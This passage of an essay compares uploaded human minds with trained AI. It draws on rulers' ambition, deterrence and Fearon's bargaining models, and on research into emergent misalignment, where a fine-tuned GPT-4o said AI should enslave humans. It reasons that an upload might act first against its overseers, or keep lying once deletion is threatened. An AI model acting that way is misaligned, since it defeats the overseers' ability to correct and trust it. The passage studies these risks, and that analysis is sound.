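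Two chapters later he added that some people enjoy conquest and pursue it further than their safety requires. Their neighbours, who would happily live within modest bounds, then have to expand too, because those who only defend themselves don't last long. A few people with limitless ambition can therefore make everyone else act as if they shared it. An outside observer would see only the conquests, and couldn't easily tell the greedy kings from the frightened ones.

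### A choice between some and all

Let x be the share of all resources that a mind controls, from 0 to 1, and let u(x) be how much the mind values having that share. Its preference is *satiable* if there is some share s beyond which more adds little or nothing, so that u(x) is practically equal to u(s) for every x above s. Otherwise it is *unsatiable*. The simplest unsatiable mind values resources in proportion to their amount, u(x) = x, so it values the last 1% of resources as much as the first 1%.

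Suppose a mind must choose between a guaranteed 1% of all resources and a 50% chance of getting everything, with nothing if it loses. If 1% fully satisfies the mind, it values 1% and everything equally, at 1. The gamble is then worth only 0.5, so it takes the guaranteed share, and it would do so even if the chance of winning were 99%. A mind that values resources in proportion to their amount values the guaranteed share at 0.01 and the gamble at 0.5, so it gambles. It would prefer the gamble at any chance of winning above 1%.

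Real people might fall between these extremes or want something else. Some may value each doubling of their resources equally, so that going from one million to two million matters as much as going from one billion to two billion. Suppose such a person would return to private life after losing the gamble, with a billionth of the world's resources, roughly what a well-off household owns. From there, reaching 1% of the world takes seven multiplications by ten, and reaching all of it takes nine. If losing counts as 0 and winning everything counts as 1, the certain 1% counts as about 0.78. To someone who cares only about being first, 1% is worthless if somebody else has more.

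| What the mind cares about | Value of 1% for certain | Value of an even chance of everything | Choice | Chance of winning at which it would start to gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Having enough, where 1% is enough | 1 | 0.5 | Takes the 1% | Never |
| Amount, in proportion | 0.01 | 0.5 | Gambles | Above 1% |
| Each doubling equally | 0.78 | 0.5 | Takes the 1% | Above 78% |
| Being first | 0 | 0.5 | Gambles | Any chance at all |

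The person who values doublings always wants more, as Aristotle described, yet he accepts the offer. The danger here depends on how much a mind would risk for more, which is easy to miss when people argue about whether desire has an end. The desire to be first, by contrast, has a definite end, but reaching it requires everyone else's defeat, and two people who both want to be first can't divide anything between them in a way that satisfies both. Still, this desire can be satisfied with little. Plutarch reports that Julius Caesar, passing a poor village in the Alps, said he would rather be first there than second in Rome.

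### How much money people say they want

Economics textbooks usually start from the idea that people have unlimited wants and limited means. Bain (2022), a psychologist, objects in *How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life?* that economists often present this as a basic fact about human nature. To test it, Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, asked 7,860 people on six continents to imagine their absolutely ideal life and say how much money they would need for it, without worrying about how they would get it. The options ranged from $10,000 to $100 billion, and the top amount would have made them the richest person in the world at the time, according to CUSP's *Is modern economics built on a lie?*

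In 86% of the countries most people chose $10 million or less, and in a few most chose $1 million or less. Fewer than a quarter of all respondents picked the top figure, with the share ranging from 8% in one country to 39% in another. The share didn't depend on how developed the country was. Unlimited wants were more common where people put the group first and accepted large differences in power, but Bath Spa University's *Who wants to be a billionaire?* mentions China as an exception, where few people had unlimited wants.

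The world's households own more than $400 trillion, so 1% of that is more than $4 trillion, or 400,000 times the ideal most people named. If those people meant what they said, they would take the certain 1% without hesitation.

People who name a finite sum might not stay satisfied with it. Someone who names $10 million may well accept $20 million if they can have it without giving anything up. Most economic theory needs only the weaker claim that people prefer more to less, and the survey doesn't refute that. But a faint preference for more wouldn't make anyone bet a fortune, so the stronger claim that Bain and Bongiorno tested, that people's wants are unlimited, is the relevant one for predicting what a powerful mind would risk.

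The evidence that wants grow is more troubling. Economists answered the survey of ideal lives by citing work by Richard Easterlin and colleagues on American data from 1975 to 1991. People had marked which expensive goods on a list belonged to the good life and which they already owned. Easterlin concluded that as people acquired things they came to want others, much as Aristotle said of the two obols. The psychologists Bain and Bongiorno went back to the data, which covered 11,865 people, and replied in *Are people's economic wants insatiable?* that Easterlin's conclusion rested on highly selected parts of it. But they had a theory of their own to defend, and the survey can't settle the matter because it asked each person only once.

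People who are already rich are a better test. The Atlantic reported in 2018 that the Harvard researcher Michael Norton had asked more than 2,000 people worth at least a million dollars how much more they would need to be perfectly happy. He said that nearly everyone, at every level of wealth, wanted two or three times what they had. These people had no fixed ideal, but they weren't like the proportional mind either. Their answers look most like those of someone who values each doubling of wealth equally, and such a person will take a good certain offer over a coin toss for the world.

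### Who ends up ruling

Rulers tend to be more ambitious than other people. Most people who would be content with a house and a garden never try to run a country, and those who do try have to outlast rivals who badly want power. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20% of people have unlimited ambition and that they are ten times as likely as others to become rulers. In a group of 1,000 people, the 200 with unlimited ambition would then count as 2,000 against 800 for the rest, so about 71% of rulers would have unlimited ambition.

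Nobody knows the true multiplier, but the survey suggests its direction, since people with unlimited wants tended to value power and success. They were also younger. Wanting unlimited money isn't the same as wanting unlimited power, and some people get to the top by inheritance or accident. Bashar al-Assad was training as an eye doctor in London until his elder brother died in a car crash and their father called him home to become the next ruler of Syria.

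A project that chose one person to emulate could try to select against ambition by looking for someone who had held authority and given it up. But it would have to choose among volunteers, and the chance to become far more capable than any other human is likely to attract many of the people drawn to high office.

### How rulers leave office

If most rulers' ambition had a limit, many should leave office while they could still stay. *Introducing Archigos*, by Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza, describes a dataset of everyone who effectively ruled a country between 1875 and 2004, covering 3,025 spells in office across 188 countries. Half of the spells lasted less than two years, and one in twenty lasted more than sixteen. About 65% ended under the country's own rules, while 19% ended in ways that broke those rules, mostly through force or the threat of it. Another 6% ended when the ruler died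 of natural causes, and 2% ended when a foreign state removed the ruler.

The 65% figure is of limited use because it combines retirements, expired terms and election defeats, and so includes many leaders who would have liked to stay. *Regular Turnover Details*, a project to collect fuller data on leaders, criticizes Archigos for concentrating on violent exits and giving an incomplete picture of how leaders gain and lose power.

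In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Svolik studied authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. He could establish how 303 of them lost power. Members of their own regimes removed 205, more than two-thirds. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise. Assassins killed 20, and foreign powers removed 16.

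Svolik's explanation is close to Hobbes's. No court stands above a dictator and his allies to enforce a bargain between them, and violence is always possible. The allies can restrain him only by threatening to replace him, and he is safe from them only if he gathers too much power for them to do it. Few dictators manage this, and those who do, such as Stalin after his purges, have little left to fear from their inner circle. Stalin died of a stroke, a foreign army overthrew Saddam Hussein, an uprising overthrew Muammar Gaddafi, and Fidel Castro retired after ruling Cuba for half a century. So Hobbes was right that more power can make a ruler safer, at least from his colleagues. This makes greedy dictators and frightened ones look alike, because both have reason to strip their allies of power.

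Term limits are a cleaner test, since they set a date by which an elected president must leave office or find a way around the law. Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020), in *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, examined 234 terms in 106 countries that were due to end after 2000 and found 60 attempts to get around the limit, about one for every four terms. They estimate that about a third of the presidents who reached the end of their permitted time tried to stay, and about half outside the world's strongest democracies.

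None of the sixty presidents who tried to stay in power past their term limits simply ignored the constitution. Forty tried to amend it, and others drafted a new one, asked friendly judges to reinterpret the limit, postponed the election or installed a successor they hoped to control. About two-thirds of the attempts succeeded, and popular resistance usually stopped the rest. Versteeg and colleagues found only one court that had stopped a president. Colombia's court blocked Álvaro Uribe, who had already won one extension that let him run in 2006, from getting another.

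So most presidents left on time, even though attempts to stay succeeded fairly often, but not all of them were satisfied. Jerry Rawlings of Ghana admitted that he had wanted to stay but dropped the idea because he knew it would fail, so the study rightly records no attempt. Others must have had the same thought and kept it to themselves. The success rate also makes staying look easier than it was, because presidents who expected to fail, as Rawlings did, never tried and so weren't counted.

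### What awaits a ruler who goes

Leaders may stay in power because they want more, or because they worry about what might happen to them if they leave. The Archigos dataset records what happened to leaders in the year after they lost power.

| How the leader lost office | Leaders | Unharmed | Exile | Prison | Death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular exit | 1,893 | 93% | 5% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Irregular removal by domestic opponents | 567 | 19% | 43% | 18% | 20% |
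| Removal by a foreign state | 72 | 22% | 54% | 22% | 1% |

Haiti had eight changes of president between December 1908 and July 1915. Goemans and colleagues list the presidents' fates in order: exile, exile, death in an explosion, prison, exile, execution, exile, and being dragged out of the French legation and torn to pieces by a mob. People still wanted the job. One explanation the researchers offer is that prominent men outside the presidency were also in danger from whoever held it, and could make a fortune by holding it themselves.

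Goemans (2008), in *Which Way Out?*, argues that leaders think about how they might lose office as well as whether they will. His earlier work used this to explain why German and Russian leaders kept fighting the First World War after they realised they were losing. He also describes Idi Amin of Uganda, who invaded Tanzania in 1978 when his own army was in revolt. Observers at the time thought his main aim was to deal with the mutineers, and the Tanzanians later found the bodies of 120 Ugandan soldiers in a place the fighting had not reached. An invasion like this can look like boundless ambition, though Amin was trying to survive.

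The table doesn't show how safe a dictator would be if he resigned, however. Many of the regular exits come from countries where former leaders retire in peace, and a man who has ruled by terror can't assume that their 7% applies to him. The table also follows leaders for only one year after they leave office. Archigos lists Augusto Pinochet, the Chilean dictator, as unpunished because British police arrested him in 1998, eight years after he gave up the presidency. Outgoing rulers understand the danger, and *Authoritarianism and the Elite Origins of Democracy* documents how they write legal immunities for themselves into the constitutions they leave behind.

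Some presidents seem to mind leaving office less if they can come back. Dixon and Landau (2020), in *Constitutional End Games*, argue that would-be authoritarians comply more readily with a limit that forces them out for a term than with one that bars them for life. Alexander Hamilton made much the same point in 1788, when he wrote that an ambitious man who had to step down permanently would be strongly tempted to prolong his power at any personal risk. A president is just as exposed to prosecution during a temporary absence, so fear alone doesn't explain this very well, and the prospect of returning must matter to them in itself.

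### Sulla, Diocletian and Washington

A few rulers have given up enormous power when nobody could force them to. They are famous partly because doing so is so unusual, and each of them kept a good deal.

Lucius Cornelius Sulla won a Roman civil war in 82 BC and became dictator with no fixed term. He published lists of enemies whom anyone could kill for a reward, settled his soldiers on confiscated land, filled the Senate with supporters and cut back the powers of the tribunes, officials supposed to protect ordinary citizens. By 79 BC he had resigned and moved to the country, where he died of an illness the following year. The historian Appian, writing two centuries later, was astonished that a man who had killed so many people dared to walk about as a private citizen. But Sulla was still protected, as Appian explained, because he had 120,000 veterans across Italy and 10,000 freed slaves in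 Rome who needed him alive and unpunished to keep what he had given them.

After Sulla resigned as dictator, according to Appian, a young man followed him home one day, shouting insults, and Sulla remarked that this boy would stop the next man from giving up such power. Julius Caesar reportedly said that Sulla hadn't known his political ABC when he resigned. Caesar became dictator for life early in 44 BC, and senators stabbed him to death within weeks.

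Diocletian became Roman emperor in 284, after a half-century in which Rome had more than twenty emperors, most of whom died violently. He divided the work of governing among four rulers, fell seriously ill, and abdicated on 1 May 305, when he was about sixty. He retired to a fortified palace at Split. When his former colleagues asked him to return a few years later, he is supposed to have told them that they would never suggest it if they could see the cabbages he had planted. The Christian writer Lactantius, who hated him for persecuting Christians, claims that a younger colleague bullied him into resigning. Even if that is true, he later turned down the chance to come back.

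Diocletian's retirement endangered his family. One of the new emperors banished Diocletian's widowed daughter Valeria after she refused to marry him, and ignored her father's repeated requests to send her home. Another later had her and her mother beheaded. A ruler who knew this would have had good reason to stay in power until he died, even if he wanted to retire.

George Washington risked the least by giving up power. He resigned command of the American army in 1783, having angrily rejected a colonel's suggestion that he become king, and left the presidency in 1797 after two terms, although the constitution then set no limit. He went back to a plantation of about 8,000 acres, worked by more than 300 enslaved people. Resigning had improved his reputation, and his successor had no wish to put him on trial. If he most wanted a good name, leaving was the best way to get it, so his case shows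 that an ambition for honour can be satisfied with little sacrifice in a country that honours people for giving up power. It is weak evidence of what he would have done in Diocletian's place.

### Appetite and fear

A ruler with an unlimited appetite for power and one who fears what would follow resignation will often do the same things, but the frightened ruler may step down if he is offered a safe way out, while the other will stay.

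Maximian, Diocletian's fellow senior emperor, reluctantly abdicated on the same day under the same arrangement, and he too had a comfortable retirement. Within two years he was back, supporting his son's claim to the throne. The other emperors made him step down again in 308, and he died in 310 after one more attempt to seize power. The two men had held the same rank for nearly twenty years, and it would have been hard to predict from their office, their wealth or the danger they faced that Diocletian would be happy growing vegetables and Maximian would not.

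The earlier example of choosing between 1% and an even chance of everything assumed that the 1% was secure. To put Hobbes's argument in numbers, suppose instead that the contented mind has only a 40% chance of keeping its share. Staying put is then worth 0.4 and the gamble is still worth 0.5, so it gambles, as the proportional mind does.

The contented mind is still easier to live with when its position is fairly safe, because a modest risk of failure deters it from seizing more. Suppose it holds 1% with a 95% chance of keeping it, and seizing a second 1% would raise that chance to 97.5%, but it would lose everything if the attempt failed. It gains by trying only if the chance of failure is below about 2.6% (1 − 0.95 ÷ 0.975). The proportional mind also values doubling its holdings, so it should try even when the chance of failure is as high as 51% (1 − 0.95 ÷ 1.95).

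Security can never reach 100%, so a mind that cares enough about being safe may never stop seeking more of it. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* similarly argues that an AI with a finite goal could keep using resources forever to become more certain that it had reached the goal. Paranoia has this effect on people. After the purges, Stalin's officials no longer had any realistic means of removing him, yet he was preparing more arrests when he died.

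Age is part of what limits human ambition. Sulla and Diocletian were both about sixty when they retired, Diocletian while recovering from an illness, and Washington was 65. An upload would not get old. A ruler who faces a 1% risk of ruin each year has a 67% chance of getting through forty years, which he might well accept. Over a thousand years the chance falls to about one in 23,000, so a mind that expected to live that long would have far more reason to remove every possible threat, even if its tastes were modest.

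An upload could also copy itself. If one person would be content with $10 million, a million copies would need $10 trillion to be content, and the total would rise with each further copy.

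## What can others do with a motive once they know it?

An auditor who suspects a company's treasurer can lock the accounts, which works whatever he wants. She can also threaten to go to the police, but that works only if he fears prison. The threat is more relevant to the case for human-derived minds, because people too weak to stop a powerful mind might still be able to give it reasons to behave.

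### "Interest will not lie"

The economist Albert Hirschman traced the history of this hope in *The Passions and the Interests* (1977). By the seventeenth century many European writers doubted that religion or moral teaching could restrain rulers, and some proposed setting one desire against another. They came to trust self-interest most. In 1638 the duke of Rohan, a French Protestant general, wrote that princes command peoples and interest commands princes. If a prince followed his interest, other princes could work out what he would do and what he would accept. An English proverb held that "interest will not lie".

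Eighteenth-century writers applied the idea to everyone, and by then "interest" usually meant money. The French philosopher Montesquieu thought commerce had made kings somewhat more restrained. Kings had long robbed Jewish merchants, but robbery became unprofitable once the merchants began using bills of exchange, written orders for payment that let them move their wealth abroad without a trace. On this account, the kings were as greedy as ever, but the merchants had changed how the kings' greed led them to act.

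James Steuart, a Scottish economist, argued in 1767 that nobody could govern a people who cared nothing for their own interests. Each citizen would have their own idea of the public good, and many might ruin the country while trying to serve it. Steuart would presumably have found a selfish upload easier to govern than an idealistic one. Yudkowsky and Soares would instead pick researchers for their visible altruism, and such people are hard to bribe.

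*Homo Politicus* (2016) recounts that Hirschman thought these writers were too optimistic. He also thought they had an impoverished psychology because they reduced every motive to interest. He recalled Alexis de Tocqueville's warning that people absorbed in making money may let a despot take charge if he keeps order. Some of the German industrialists who welcomed Hitler's government in 1933 fit that warning well.

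### What a threat needs

In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished brute force from coercion. Brute force takes or blocks something directly, and it works on weeds and floods as well as on armies. Coercion changes what someone chooses to do by threatening to hurt them. A police officer can drag a prisoner to jail, or can use an arm hold that hurts only when the prisoner resists, so that he walks there himself. *Deterrence*, which prevents an act by a credible threat of harm, is a form of coercion.

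For a threat to work, the target must have something to lose, and whoever makes the threat must know what it is. The target must understand which act will bring the harm, and believe that the harm will follow if he does it and won't if he refrains. Someone who expects to die whatever he does has no reason to obey. The two sides also can't want exactly opposite things, because if each enjoyed the other's pain above everything else, neither would have any reason to stop.

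Familiarity with human motives mostly helps in working out what a target fears. It's easy to guess without research that a treasurer would hate prison, for example. Familiarity helps less with credibility, which depends on what the target thinks of the person making the threat. In a passage reprinted in Isegoria's *Nations have been known to bluff* (2026), Schelling remarks that no one seemed to doubt that American troops would defend California, but that he had heard Frenchmen doubt whether American missiles would strike Russia if Russia attacked France. Soviet leaders feared nuclear war equally in both cases, but they could be less sure that the Americans would act to defend France.

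A threat can also hurt the wrong person. Schelling points out that German bombs terrified Londoners in 1940, but that Churchill saw a few casualties and late trains as an inefficiency to manage and would not surrender because of them. Sanctions against a dictator often have the same defect.

Soldiers tend to dislike this way of thinking, according to *Coercion Theory* (2020), because it makes success depend on the enemy's cooperation. Success does depend on it, since the enemy has to understand the threat, believe it and decide to comply.

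### Known interests, and war anyway

If two sides each know what the other wants, and fighting would hurt both, they should be able to find a deal. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) examines why they sometimes fight anyway. In the paper's example, two states are dividing $100. Either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 on average to each side (0.5 × 100 − 20), so both would prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

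More generally, call A's chance of winning p, and write cA and cB for what each side would lose by fighting, as a share of the prize. If neither side likes gambling, both prefer peace whenever A's share lies between p − cA and p + cB. This holds even for a mind that values resources in proportion to their amount. Such a mind would choose a war with even odds over 1% of the world, but it would accept 40%. Unlimited ambition therefore doesn't rule out a bargain, but the other side has to give up a lot, and more as the mind gets stronger. At a 99% chance of winning, the same mind would want at least $79 of the $100.

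Fearon assumes that leaders don't prefer a gamble to a guaranteed share equal to its average payoff. He compares leaders who would choose the gamble to compulsive gamblers, and suggests Hitler as a possible exception to this assumption.

Bargaining can fail because each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other doesn't, and has reason to lie about them. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military action against Serbia. Germany's foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warning changed little. The Germans understood what Russia wanted, but Russia would have given the same warning whether or not it meant to fight. The German chancellor was hiding how firmly he backed Austria, partly to keep Britain from seeing Germany as the aggressor. This stopped him from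 asking the British plainly what they would do, and the British may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July.

Russia made a similar mistake about Japan ten years earlier. The tsar's advisers were almost certain they could beat Japan and thought it wouldn't dare attack. The Japanese chief of staff, who had much better intelligence, put Japan's chances at about even. He couldn't correct the Russians because they wouldn't have believed him without proof, and proof would have revealed how he planned to win.

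Actions can persuade when words don't, if they involve enough loss or risk that someone bluffing would avoid them. For example, a government can mobilise troops or publicly stake its reputation. Fearon shows that such signals may raise the risk of war, because they make it harder to back down.

His other main explanation is a bigger problem for anyone relying on familiar motives, because it applies even when each side understands the other completely. In a simplified version of his model, the two states must divide $100 every year for ten years. A war costs each side $20 once, and the winner takes all the money from then on. This year they are equally strong, but from next year A would win a war with probability 80%.

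| What B does | What B can expect over ten years |
|---|---|
| Fights now | 0.5 × 1,000 − 20 = $480 |
| Waits, and receives the whole $100 this year | 100 + (0.2 × 900 − 20) = $260 |
| Splits every year equally with A | $500 |

Both sides would prefer the equal split to war. But next year A will be able to push B down to $160 for the remaining nine years, because that is all B could then expect from fighting. B can't rely on A's promise not to do this unless somebody can enforce it, so B attacks now, even though neither side is unusually greedy or mistaken about anything.

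An upload about to receive much faster hardware is in A's position. It may sincerely promise to treat its overseers well, and they may know its character as well as anyone can, but they will have no way to hold it to the promise after the upgrade. This gives them a reason to act against it early, and the upload, which can foresee this, has a reason to act first. Fearon notes that a rising state can sometimes avoid this problem by giving up part of its new strength. The equivalent for an upload would be accepting a limit on its speed or number of copies that it could not later remove.

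### Buying peace

*Appeasement* means preventing an act by granting part of what the other side wants. Powell (1996), in *Uncertainty, Shifting Power, and Appeasement*, models Britain in the 1930s as a declining state unsure of a rising state's aims. The declining state would rather give way than fight if those aims are limited, but if they are unlimited, it would rather fight as early as possible because it is getting weaker.

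Invented figures can illustrate how confident a government must be that its enemy's aims are limited before it makes a concession. Suppose the concession does 3 units of harm, a war now would do 10, and a war later, after the concession has strengthened the enemy, would do 25. If q is the chance that the enemy's aims are limited, conceding does 3 + 25 × (1 − q) units of harm on average, which is less than 10 only when q is above 72%. But if the government can use the delay to rearm, so that the later war would do only 12 units of harm, conceding makes sense whenever q is above about 42%.

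In September 1938 Hitler threatened war over the Sudetenland, the border region of Czechoslovakia where about three million German speakers lived. He called it his last territorial demand in Europe. At Munich, Britain, France and Italy agreed to let him have it, and the Czechoslovak government was excluded from the talks. Until then Hitler had claimed land with a largely German population, so his record was as consistent with wanting to unite Germans as with wanting conquest. Chamberlain acted at least in part on the first reading, which proved wrong when German troops entered Prague in March 1939.

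The concession also strengthened Germany's position for its next demand. The Sudetenland held the mountain fortifications that protected the rest of the country, and without them Prague fell with hardly a shot. Germany acquired the Czech army's weapons, including tanks that its divisions drove into France in 1940. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon, 1996) analyses concessions that help the other side take more. Munich damaged Britain's credibility too. After Chamberlain promised to defend Poland, Hitler told his generals that his enemies were little worms, and that he had seen them at Munich.

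This verdict is less settled among scholars than in public memory. Ripsman and Levy (2008), in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?*, argue that British leaders recognised the Nazi danger and were mainly delaying a war until they had rearmed. This has some support, since the Royal Air Force had few modern fighters in 1938 and hundreds by 1940. But Germany was rearming as well, and Chamberlain privately praised Hitler's word, which doesn't sound like playing for time. *When states appease* (2014) adds that Chamberlain and his allies had strong electoral reasons to spend money at home. DiMuccio (1998), in *The Study of Appeasement in International Relations*, complains that politicians and journalists have mostly ignored the research and generalised from this one disaster.

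Treisman (2004) argues against a general rule of refusing appeasement, because a government has limited resources and fighting one challenger may use up what it needs to deter the others. The usual argument for the rule is that giving way to one challenger reveals weakness and invites the rest. Around 1900, the United States pressed Britain over a canal in Central America and the border of Alaska, and Britain gave way on both so that it could concentrate its navy against Germany. The concessions did not lead to larger demands, because the Americans wanted to dominate their own hemisphere and nothing Britain conceded there made London easier to attack, though this is easier to see now than it was then.

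### How often threats succeed

In *What Makes Deterrence Work?* (1984), the political scientists Paul Huth and Bruce Russett collected 54 cases between 1900 and 1980 in which one state threatened to attack another and a third threatened to defend the target. Deterrence succeeded in 31 of them (57%). It succeeded more often when the defender had close trade and military ties to the target, while nuclear weapons mattered much less.

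In *Deterrence: The Elusive Dependent Variable* (1990), Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein re-examined Huth and Russett's cases and rejected most of them. They argued that a case should count only if the supposed attacker seriously intended to attack and the defender actually tried to prevent it, and only about ten cases met that standard. Huth and Russett replied that their critics had applied the definitions loosely. The dispute matters here because it is about motives. A threat deters nothing if its target never meant to attack, and historians with decades of hindsight and access to archives could not agree on whether particular leaders had meant to.

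Threats meant to make a government change course seem to fail more often. Todd Sechser (2011), in *Militarized Compellent Threats*, listed 210 demands backed by a threat of force between 1918 and 2001 and judged that about 41% succeeded. This figure can't be compared directly with Huth and Russett's, since the cases and counting rules differ. Both lists also leave out the successes in which a ruler never starts a crisis because he fears the response.

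In an earlier article, *Goliath's Curse* (2010), Sechser explained why powerful states so often fail to get what they demand from weak ones. The weak state usually believes the threat, but it expects that if it gives in, the stronger state will make another demand. It may therefore resist from the start to gain a reputation for being troublesome. It lacks what Schelling called assurance, in this case that the demands will stop, and a stronger challenger finds that harder to give. A mind far more capable than everyone around it would have the same problem with people, even if it sincerely wanted only one thing.

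### Exile

For most of the twentieth century, other governments could offer a cornered dictator the safe exile he badly wanted. Idi Amin, for example, lived in Saudi Arabia until he died in 2003. In *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, Daniel Krcmaric (2018) studied how this changed after international courts began to pursue former rulers. He takes the turning point to be 1998, when Pinochet was arrested in London and the treaty creating the International Criminal Court was adopted. Before then, rulers responsible for mass atrocities went into exile about as often as other rulers. Afterwards, they were about six times less likely to do so than other rulers.

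After 1998, dictators still wanted to live and stay out of prison, and nothing in this result suggests that their characters had changed. But other governments could no longer make a believable promise of safe exile. Charles Taylor of Liberia accepted asylum in Nigeria in 2003. Less than three years later, Nigeria handed him over to face trial, and he received a fifty-year sentence. Anyone offering exile to a ruler with a similar record now has to explain why that ruler won't be handed over too.

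In *The Justice Dilemma* (2020), Krcmaric argues that the prospect of trial also discourages some rulers from committing atrocities, so he doesn't conclude that the courts were a mistake. But the same threat traps rulers who have already committed them. Overseers would create a similar problem if they announced that they would delete any upload that deceived them. An upload that had told one serious lie would have nothing more to lose by telling others.

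### Which vices respond

Greed is the easiest motive to work with, though buying off a greedy person is risky. According to the *Anglo-Saxon Chronicle*, the English paid Viking raiders 10,000 pounds to leave in 991, made several more payments, and paid 48,000 pounds in 1012. A Danish king conquered the country the next year. But in 1012 the crews of forty-five ships also changed sides and agreed to defend England in return for their keep. Money can therefore hire greedy people as well as delay them, but only if they can't simply take the treasury, and the English were steadily losing their ability to stop them.

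Michael McCullough, Robert Kurzban and Benjamin Tabak (2013), in *Cognitive Systems for Revenge and Forgiveness*, argue that natural selection favoured the desire for revenge because it deterred others, including those who only witnessed the revenge, from harming people who had it. They argue that forgiveness evolved alongside it to save relationships that were still worth having. Claims about what a trait evolved to do are hard to test, but experiments support part of this one. In 2002 Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter had students contribute money to a common fund in groups that changed every round, so nobody met the same person twice. More than four in five paid at least once to punish someone who had contributed too little, though they could never gain from it, and contributions rose when punishment was possible.

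This willingness to accept losses for no gain makes a vengeful person's threats credible. Schelling observes that killing a hundred million people after a Soviet attack would do nothing to stop the attack, so a coolly calculating president might not retaliate, and an attacker might count on that. An attacker could not count on it if the president were known to be vengeful. But a vengeful person is also hard to deal with, because he may go on hurting people after they have given in. Threats don't work well on him either, since he cares little about his own losses.

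People who want revenge will sometimes accept payment instead. The law code of King Æthelberht of Kent, from about 600, required anyone who killed an ordinary free man to pay 100 shillings. Many societies have set similar payments, which suggests that enough people would accept the money for the system to be useful.

Reassurance doesn't work on paranoid people, because they can always find a hostile explanation for a friendly act. Even mild suspicion has this effect. The political scientist Ole Holsti studied the statements of John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state from 1953 to 1959, and found that he attributed Soviet conciliation to weakness and almost never to good will. When Moscow announced in 1956 that it would cut its forces by more than a million men, Dulles said he would rather have them standing guard than making atomic bombs. A clinically paranoid person, which Dulles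 was not, could see each concession as a trap, and would be better left alone with as few sudden changes around them as possible.

Concessions can satisfy ambition if it has a limit, and the history of rulers suggests that it sometimes does. The desire to be first is harder to satisfy, because only one person can be first. Fearon thinks that even indivisible prizes need not cause wars in principle. Two claimants to a throne could take turns or draw lots, and Mafia bosses have reportedly used lotteries to allocate construction contracts among families. Powell (2006) argues that such prizes create a commitment problem, not a separate kind of obstacle. Both claimants might prefer a lottery to a war, but the loser would still have an army and no reason to respect the result.

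### Something to lose

Schelling notes that a driver can threaten other drivers with a collision because they value their limbs, but that the threat "will not work against an unmanned vehicle". Threats work only on someone who can suffer a loss, rewards on someone who can enjoy a gain, and promises on someone who can believe them. People naturally have all these capacities, which is the best practical reason to prefer a mind derived from a human.

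Uploading might remove some of the leverage that comes from knowing a person's motives. An upload wouldn't get hungry or grow old, and its builders might leave out physical pain. If the copy was faithful, it would presumably still care about its children, its reputation and its own survival. But survival means something different to a person with backups. If overseers destroyed one of a thousand copies, that copy would lose everything, while the others might regard the loss as damage they could repair.

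An upload would also find it hard to believe promises made to it, because the company running it can edit, pause or sell it, and the managers who promise not to may be gone in a year. An upload with legal rights and its own money would be easier to bargain with, because it would have something to lose and could take complaints to court. But it could also use those rights and that money against people if the bargain broke down.

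Minds that share motives can influence each other. An upload would know without study that an overseer with gambling debts might take a bribe and that one with children might give in to a threat. An AI trained on human writing knows this too, but it is much less clear whether the AI wants anything people could offer in return.

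## How unfamiliar are the failures of trained AI?

Human-derived minds of great ability don't exist yet, so the evidence about them has to come from ordinary people. Since 2025, researchers have built up a record of how trained AI goes wrong. We can use that record to check the argument's fifth premise, that nobody knows the failures of trained AI as well as they know greed or vengeance.

### Two reasons to expect alien motives

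Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI trained to please its users could end up wanting something that merely accompanied user satisfaction during training. Engineers reward outputs they like rather than writing a goal into a language model, and training strengthens whatever inside the network happened to produce those outputs. Many different drives could lead to the same good behaviour in training, and nobody chooses among them. Natural selection similarly favoured human ancestors who ate energy-rich food, and people ended up liking sweetness, which they now get from sweeteners with almost no energy.

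*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also argues that an AI with a large mixture of drives will probably have at least one insatiable drive, which makes the whole mixture insatiable. The probability depends heavily on the number of drives. If each drive had an independent 5% chance of being insatiable (an invented figure), the chance of at least one insatiable drive would be about 23% with five drives and 92% with fifty. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith doubts that the book gives a strong reason to expect many drives, since an AI might end up fixed on a single odd thing, such as its own version of reward.

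Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (tsvibt) gave a different reason in 2023. He thinks people understand one another largely by using their own minds as models. Someone who sees a colleague looking for a coffee cup can roughly predict what the colleague will do next, because they both think of cups in much the same way. A goal affects the world only through the concepts, skills and habits around it, and two humans share most of these. If an AI's were very different, an observer could know its goal and still not know how it would pursue it. The observer would have to rely on patterns in the AI's past behaviour, and Benson-Tilsen expects these to break when the AI applies its abilities in a new setting.

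He allows for exceptions, since law, negotiation and mathematical proof may constrain any capable mind in similar ways. He also says the reasoning might all be wrong. He thinks an AI that did work like a person would be easy to scale up, so it could become far more capable very quickly. An upload would have the same problem.

Using one's own mind as a model also works less well on humans than this account suggests. All 110 people Milgram asked were sure they would disobey him, though many participants in his experiments obeyed. The 110 were predicting their own behavior, so they had the closest possible model.

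### Bad code and bad character

*Fine-tuning* means training a finished model further on a narrow set of examples. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with code, each paired with a reply that contained a security hole and didn't mention it. They then asked the model eight open-ended questions unrelated to code. About 20% of its answers were malicious, and in some it said AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. Betley's group called this *emergent misalignment*. The effect disappeared in their tests when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for teaching purposes, so the model seemed to be responding to the intention behind the code.

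Edward Turner and colleagues, who followed up this work later in 2025, mention that experts surveyed before publication found the result highly unexpected. AI researchers had failed to predict it, much as psychiatrists had with Milgram's results.

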